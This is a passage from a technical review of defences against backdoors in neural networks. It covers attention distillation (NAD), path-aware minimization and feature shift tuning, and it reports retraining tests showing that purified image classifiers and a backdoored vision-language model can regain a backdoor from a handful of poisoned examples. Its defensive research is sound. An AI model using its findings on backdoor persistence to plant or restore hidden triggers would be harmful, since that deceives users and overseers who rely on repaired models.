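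Attention matching alone lowered the ASR by 35 points, and the relation loss alone lowered it by 28. Xia and colleagues found instead that the relation loss helped more on images. The accuracy figures are harder to explain, since each loss alone lowered accuracy slightly but the two together raised it by more than six points.

A preliminary experiment suggests that attention maps work better than raw activations in graph networks too. On PROTEINS, with the GTA attack and 5% clean data, distillation with the network's ordinary intermediate activations left an ASR of 41.08%, almost the same as fine-tuning at 42.45%. GraphNAD left an ASR of 1.49% with less data, but its relation loss contributed to that result, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attention map.

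The exact form of the map mattered less. The ASR averaged over all datasets and attacks was 3.2% with a power of 1, 1.1% with 2, 2.4% with 3 and 2.7% with 4. Comparing every pair of layers gave an average of 1.1%, against 2.9% for comparing only neighbouring layers.

The source of the clean graphs made a larger difference. When the defender repaired the AIDS network with graphs from another chemical dataset, NCI1, the ASR ranged from 0.52% to 18.04% and accuracy from 82.06% to 95.59%. The networks in all these experiments classify whole graphs. The paper leaves for future work the repair of networks that classify individual nodes, such as users in a social network.

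## Whether the backdoor is gone or only inactive

The attack success rate (ASR) measures only how often the attacker's class gets the highest score. A repair can therefore bring it close to zero by weakening the trigger's effect just enough for the correct class to score higher, even if most of the backdoor remains in the weights.

Suppose the early layers of a backdoored network respond to the checkerboard trigger with an activation of 10, and a weight of 1 passes this on to the score for "airplane". In a photograph of a frog, "frog" would lead "airplane" by 6 without the trigger, so the trigger makes "airplane" win by 4. A repair that halves the weight reduces the trigger's contribution to 5, and "frog" wins by 1. If all images were like this one, the ASR would fall from 100% to zero. But the early layers would still respond to the trigger with an activation of 10, so the backdoor would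 return if the weight rose above 0.6, whereas a network that never had a backdoor would first have to learn to respond to the trigger.

Two results suggest that NAD can leave something like this behind. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, other triggers often still worked after NAD, and in Li and colleagues' long runs, part of the backdoor returned. Since 2024, researchers have measured more directly what remains. Some retrain the purified network on a few poisoned images and measure how much of the backdoor returns. Others compare how the purified and backdoored networks respond internally to triggered images.

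### A trigger in the centre of the image

Li and colleagues' 2021 test with the BadNets square in the centre of the image shows that fine-tuning and NAD can cope very differently with a strong trigger. The table gives the full results, in per cent, for the square at four brightness levels, each planted in a separate network.

| Brightness of the square | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after NAD | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Accuracy after NAD |
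|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.51 | 4.92 | 79.26 | 80.32 |
| 50% | 7.65 | 3.98 | 77.84 | 78.91 |
| 80% | 12.65 | 4.08 | 79.91 | 80.38 |
| 100% | 90.77 | 5.83 | 79.56 | 80.41 |

Li and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning failed at full brightness because a trigger in the centre is harder to overwrite with clean images. But the square was in the centre at every brightness, so its position can't explain the jump between the last two rows. A threshold could explain it. If fine-tuning weakened the trigger's effect by a similar amount each time, the effect might have ended just below the level it needed to work in one network and above it in the other. Chance may also have contributed.

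The test shows that NAD can weaken a strong trigger much more than fine-tuning does. It doesn't show how much of the backdoor remains, because it still counts only the images that the original trigger pushes into the target class. A more informative measure would be how much the trigger raises the target class's logit in the purified network, compared with a clean network.

### Retraining on a few poisoned images

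Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested how easily a purified network relearns its backdoor. They planted four backdoors in ResNet-18 networks by poisoning 5% of CIFAR-10, then purified the networks with existing methods. They then trained each purified network for five epochs on 1,000 images, all clean except for a few poisoned ones: five for BadNets, one for Blend, ten for SSBA (a hidden trigger that differs from image to image) and two for the clean-label attack.

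The test uses so few poisoned images because a clean network can also learn a backdoor. With ten poisoned images for BadNets, the ASR of a clean network would have risen considerably, and the test could no longer have distinguished relearning a backdoor from learning one for the first time. Min and colleagues therefore trained a network that had never been backdoored in the same way. They also included an ideal repair, which fine-tunes the backdoored network on correctly labeled images that carry the real trigger, something a defender normally can't do.

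Of the five ordinary repairs, ANP prunes neurons, while I-BAU, FT-SAM and FST fine-tune the network. BTI reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the network to ignore it. The table gives the ASR in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Network | Average before retraining | BadNets after | Blend after | SSBA after | Clean-label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.72 | 0.20 | 8.12 | 1.26 | 1.33 |
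| Ideal repair | 1.34 | 1.08 | 4.93 | 2.47 | 0.41 |
| ANP | 1.48 | 100 | 54.93 | 82.74 | 97.92 |
| I-BAU | 2.88 | 100 | 100 | 93.99 | 99.29 |
| FT-SAM | 3.02 | 100 | 78.93 | 72.20 | 97.91 |
| FST | 0.66 | 100 | 99.87 | 85.53 | 90.36 |
| BTI | 1.55 | 100 | 99.80 | 68.57 | 99.97 |

Before retraining, all the networks looked about equally safe. Retraining on five poisoned images completely restored the BadNets backdoor in every network that an ordinary method had repaired, while the clean network's ASR stayed below 1%. FST had the lowest ASR before retraining and one of the highest afterwards, so a lower ASR evidently doesn't mean that less of the backdoor remains.

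The comparison with the clean network is strong evidence that the repairs left something behind. The ideal repair is a less neutral comparison because its training taught the network to ignore this particular trigger. That training, as well as the removal of the old backdoor, may make the network resist relearning.

Min and colleagues did not test NAD. Of the methods they tested, FT-SAM and FST resemble it most, since both train on clean images, and their average ASRs after retraining were 87% and 94%. NAD may well behave similarly, but it needs to be tested separately because it sometimes leaves a much weaker backdoor than fine-tuning does.

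Somebody who can retrain a network can plant a new backdoor in it anyway, so the result matters more to users who adapt a purified network to their own task with data they haven't fully checked. A few poisoned images that would do little to a clean network could restore the old backdoor.

### The path back to the backdoored network

To explain the difference, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored network, $W_0$, with those of each purified network, $W_1$:

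$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1 .$$

At $t = 1$ the mixture is the purified network, and as $t$ falls it moves in a straight line towards the backdoored one. With the ordinary repairs, the ASR tended to rise above 20% once the backdoored network made up more than half of the mixture, whereas with the ideal repair it stayed low until that share exceeded 80%.

The frog example shows the same pattern. If a repair leaves the weight at 0.5, close to the threshold of 0.6, a mixture of the repaired and backdoored networks crosses the threshold when the backdoored network supplies only 20%. If the repair had reduced the weight to zero, the backdoored network would have to supply 60%. Min and colleagues conclude that ordinary repairs stop too early, as soon as the trigger no longer determines the output.

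Their remedy, path-aware minimization (PAM), continues the repair beyond that point. At each update it moves a short distance back towards the backdoored network, calculates the gradient there and applies it to the current weights:

$$\min_{W}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\ell\!\left(f\!\left(W + \rho\,\frac{W_0 - W}{\|W_0 - W\|_2};\,x\right),\,y\right)\right].$$

The training images are the clean set and copies with BTI's reconstructed trigger, all correctly labeled, and $\rho$ is the step length. In the frog example, a weight of 0.5 already gives the right answer, so ordinary training does little to reduce it further. With $\rho = 0.3$, PAM calculates the loss at a weight of 0.8, where the trigger adds 8 and the network answers "airplane". The gradient therefore keeps reducing the weight until it is below 0.3.

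After PAM and the same retraining, ASR on CIFAR-10 averaged 4.55%, compared with 92% for BTI alone. This supports the explanation better than the mixtures do, because Min and colleagues deliberately changed the distance from the backdoored network, and the backdoor then returned much less. The repair itself lowered accuracy from 94.57% to 92.68%. On Tiny-ImageNet it lowered accuracy by almost five points, and ASR after retraining averaged 7.48% and was 14.26% for SSBA.

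Choosing $\rho$ is difficult for the same reason as choosing $\beta$ in NAD. Min and colleagues used 0.5 for two of the CIFAR-10 attacks and 0.9 for the other two, but a defender doesn't know which attack is present. They recommend choosing a value that keeps clean accuracy above a threshold, such as 92%, and report that results change little once $\rho$ exceeds 0.3.

### Comparing internal responses

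In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) examined six repairs, including NAD, by looking for the backdoor inside the purified network. They first found the neurons in the backdoored network whose activations changed most when the trigger was present, then compared how the backdoored and purified networks responded at those neurons to the same triggered images.

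The comparison uses centered kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, CKA records how similar the responses to every pair of images are, then measures how well the two sets of similarities agree. It equals 1 when they have the same pattern. To make the result easier to interpret, Zhu and colleagues rescale it with a clean network as the zero point and average over the $N$ layers:

$$\text{coefficient} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{S^{\,l}_{\text{purified}} - S^{\,l}_{\text{clean}}}{1 - S^{\,l}_{\text{clean}}},$$

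where each $S^{\,l}$ is the similarity to the backdoored network at layer $l$. If the clean network's similarity at a layer is 0.4 and the purified network's is 0.85, that layer contributes $0.45/0.6 = 0.75$.

The coefficient stayed well above zero for all six repairs, even where the ASR was almost zero. It was relatively low for I-BAU, FT-SAM and the related method SAU, and high for FST, even though FST left an average ASR of only 2.40%. Zhu and colleagues attribute FST's high coefficient to its replacing the weights of the final layers with random ones. This breaks the connection between the trigger and the target class but leaves much of the earlier response in place, as in the frog example. FST's backdoor also returned quickly in the retraining test, which fits this explanation.

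The zero point is questionable, however. A purified network starts from the backdoored network's weights, so the two are likely to respond similarly to any image, with or without the trigger. A separately trained clean network doesn't start from those weights. Part of a high coefficient may therefore reflect the shared starting point and not the backdoor. Calculating the coefficient on clean images would show how much. The ideal repair from the retraining test would also be a useful comparison because it shares the starting point too.

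Zhu and colleagues also tested whether altered versions of the original triggers could still activate the backdoor. For NAD, the average ASR over seven attacks rose from 29.04% with the original triggers to 97.16% with the altered ones. Across all six repairs, the average rise was 76.94 percentage points.

Clean networks were also vulnerable to the altered triggers in the same test, so these figures do not prove that the backdoor survived. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was 85.00% on clean networks and 93.92% on purified ones, so most of the effect did not require a backdoor. The gap was larger on Tiny-ImageNet, where the ASR was 39.76% on clean networks and 71.04% on purified ones. On average over four combinations of network and dataset, the ASR was about 18 percentage points higher on purified networks. This difference is evidence that some of the backdoor remained, though much less than the purified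 networks' ASR alone suggests.

In a similar test by Min and colleagues, altered images raised the ASR of purified networks by 66.13 points on average but barely changed that of clean networks. The separation was clearer partly because they had designed the alterations to leave a properly repaired network unaffected.

### Low poisoning rates and difficult triggers

Sometimes the backdoor remains active after repair. When Zhu and colleagues tested BackdoorBench's implementation of NAD with 5% clean data and a 10% poisoning rate, it failed against three of the seven original triggers. The ASR was 47.64% for Blend, 70.77% for SSBA and 75.47% for LF, a smooth pattern over the whole image. It was below 2% for BadNets, WaNet and IAB. The Blend result is surprising because six other studies had measured at most about 5% after NAD. It resembles NAD's failures on the clean-label and SIG attacks in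 Pang and colleagues' tests.

Poisoning fewer images can also make a backdoor harder to remove. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023), the earlier paper from Min's group that introduced FST, compared networks trained with different poisoning rates. At 10%, triggered images formed a separate group in the network's final features, and retraining only the last layer removed the backdoor. At 1%, triggered and clean images were mixed together, and retraining only the last layer was not enough.

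A plausible reason is that a network trained on many poisoned images can learn separate features for the trigger, while one trained on few relies more on features it already has. Fine-tuning on clean images may change these shared features little, because the network needs them to classify those images.

The paper's methods therefore force the features to change. One version gives the last layer new random weights and fine-tunes the whole network. Another also gives the last layer new random weights but then freezes it, so that only the earlier layers can adapt. At poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%, ASR was on average 35.61% lower with the first version than with earlier forms of fine-tuning, and 77.70% lower with the second. Pang and colleagues' partial reset forces a similar change, and it also worked against BadNets at a poisoning rate of 1%.

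Very low poisoning rates also limit the later tests, because a retraining test is informative only if the repair has first lowered the ASR. Most repairs already struggle at 1%, so Min and colleagues did not test lower rates, and they left out the clean-label attack at 1% for the same reason.

### Retraining tests in 2026

Two papers from 2026 apply the retraining test to new repairs. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* found that most methods still fail it. PAM passed for BadNets, WaNet and IAB, but not reliably for Refool, SIG and the clean-label attack Narcissus. The paper attributes these failures to backdoors that are less separate from ordinary classification or whose effect is less linear. PAM's dependence on a reconstructed trigger may also contribute, since a stripe pattern or a reflection is probably harder to reconstruct than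 a small square.

The paper's own method, BI-BAU, had an average attack success rate of 12.48% after retraining, close to that of an idealised repair. This can't be compared directly with PAM's 4.55% in the 2024 experiments, because those experiments used easier attacks.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) extends the test to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. The paper's method, OrthoPurify, removes particular directions from the model's weights. The researchers retrained purified models on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. In models purified by fine-pruning or another pruning method, 50 examples were enough to restore a high ASR. The backdoor returned much more slowly in models purified by OrthoPurify.

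They conclude that an attacker would have to rebuild the backdoor from scratch. The comparison doesn't establish this, because it includes no model that never had the backdoor. Without one, we can't tell how quickly a clean model of this size would learn the backdoor from 50 examples, or whether OrthoPurify's slower relearning matches that rate.

Backdoors meant to persist through model reuse may be even harder to remove. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) report that their backdoor kept an ASR of about 95% to 99% in students distilled on clean ImageNet images. They conclude from tests that included NAD that it resists standard defences.
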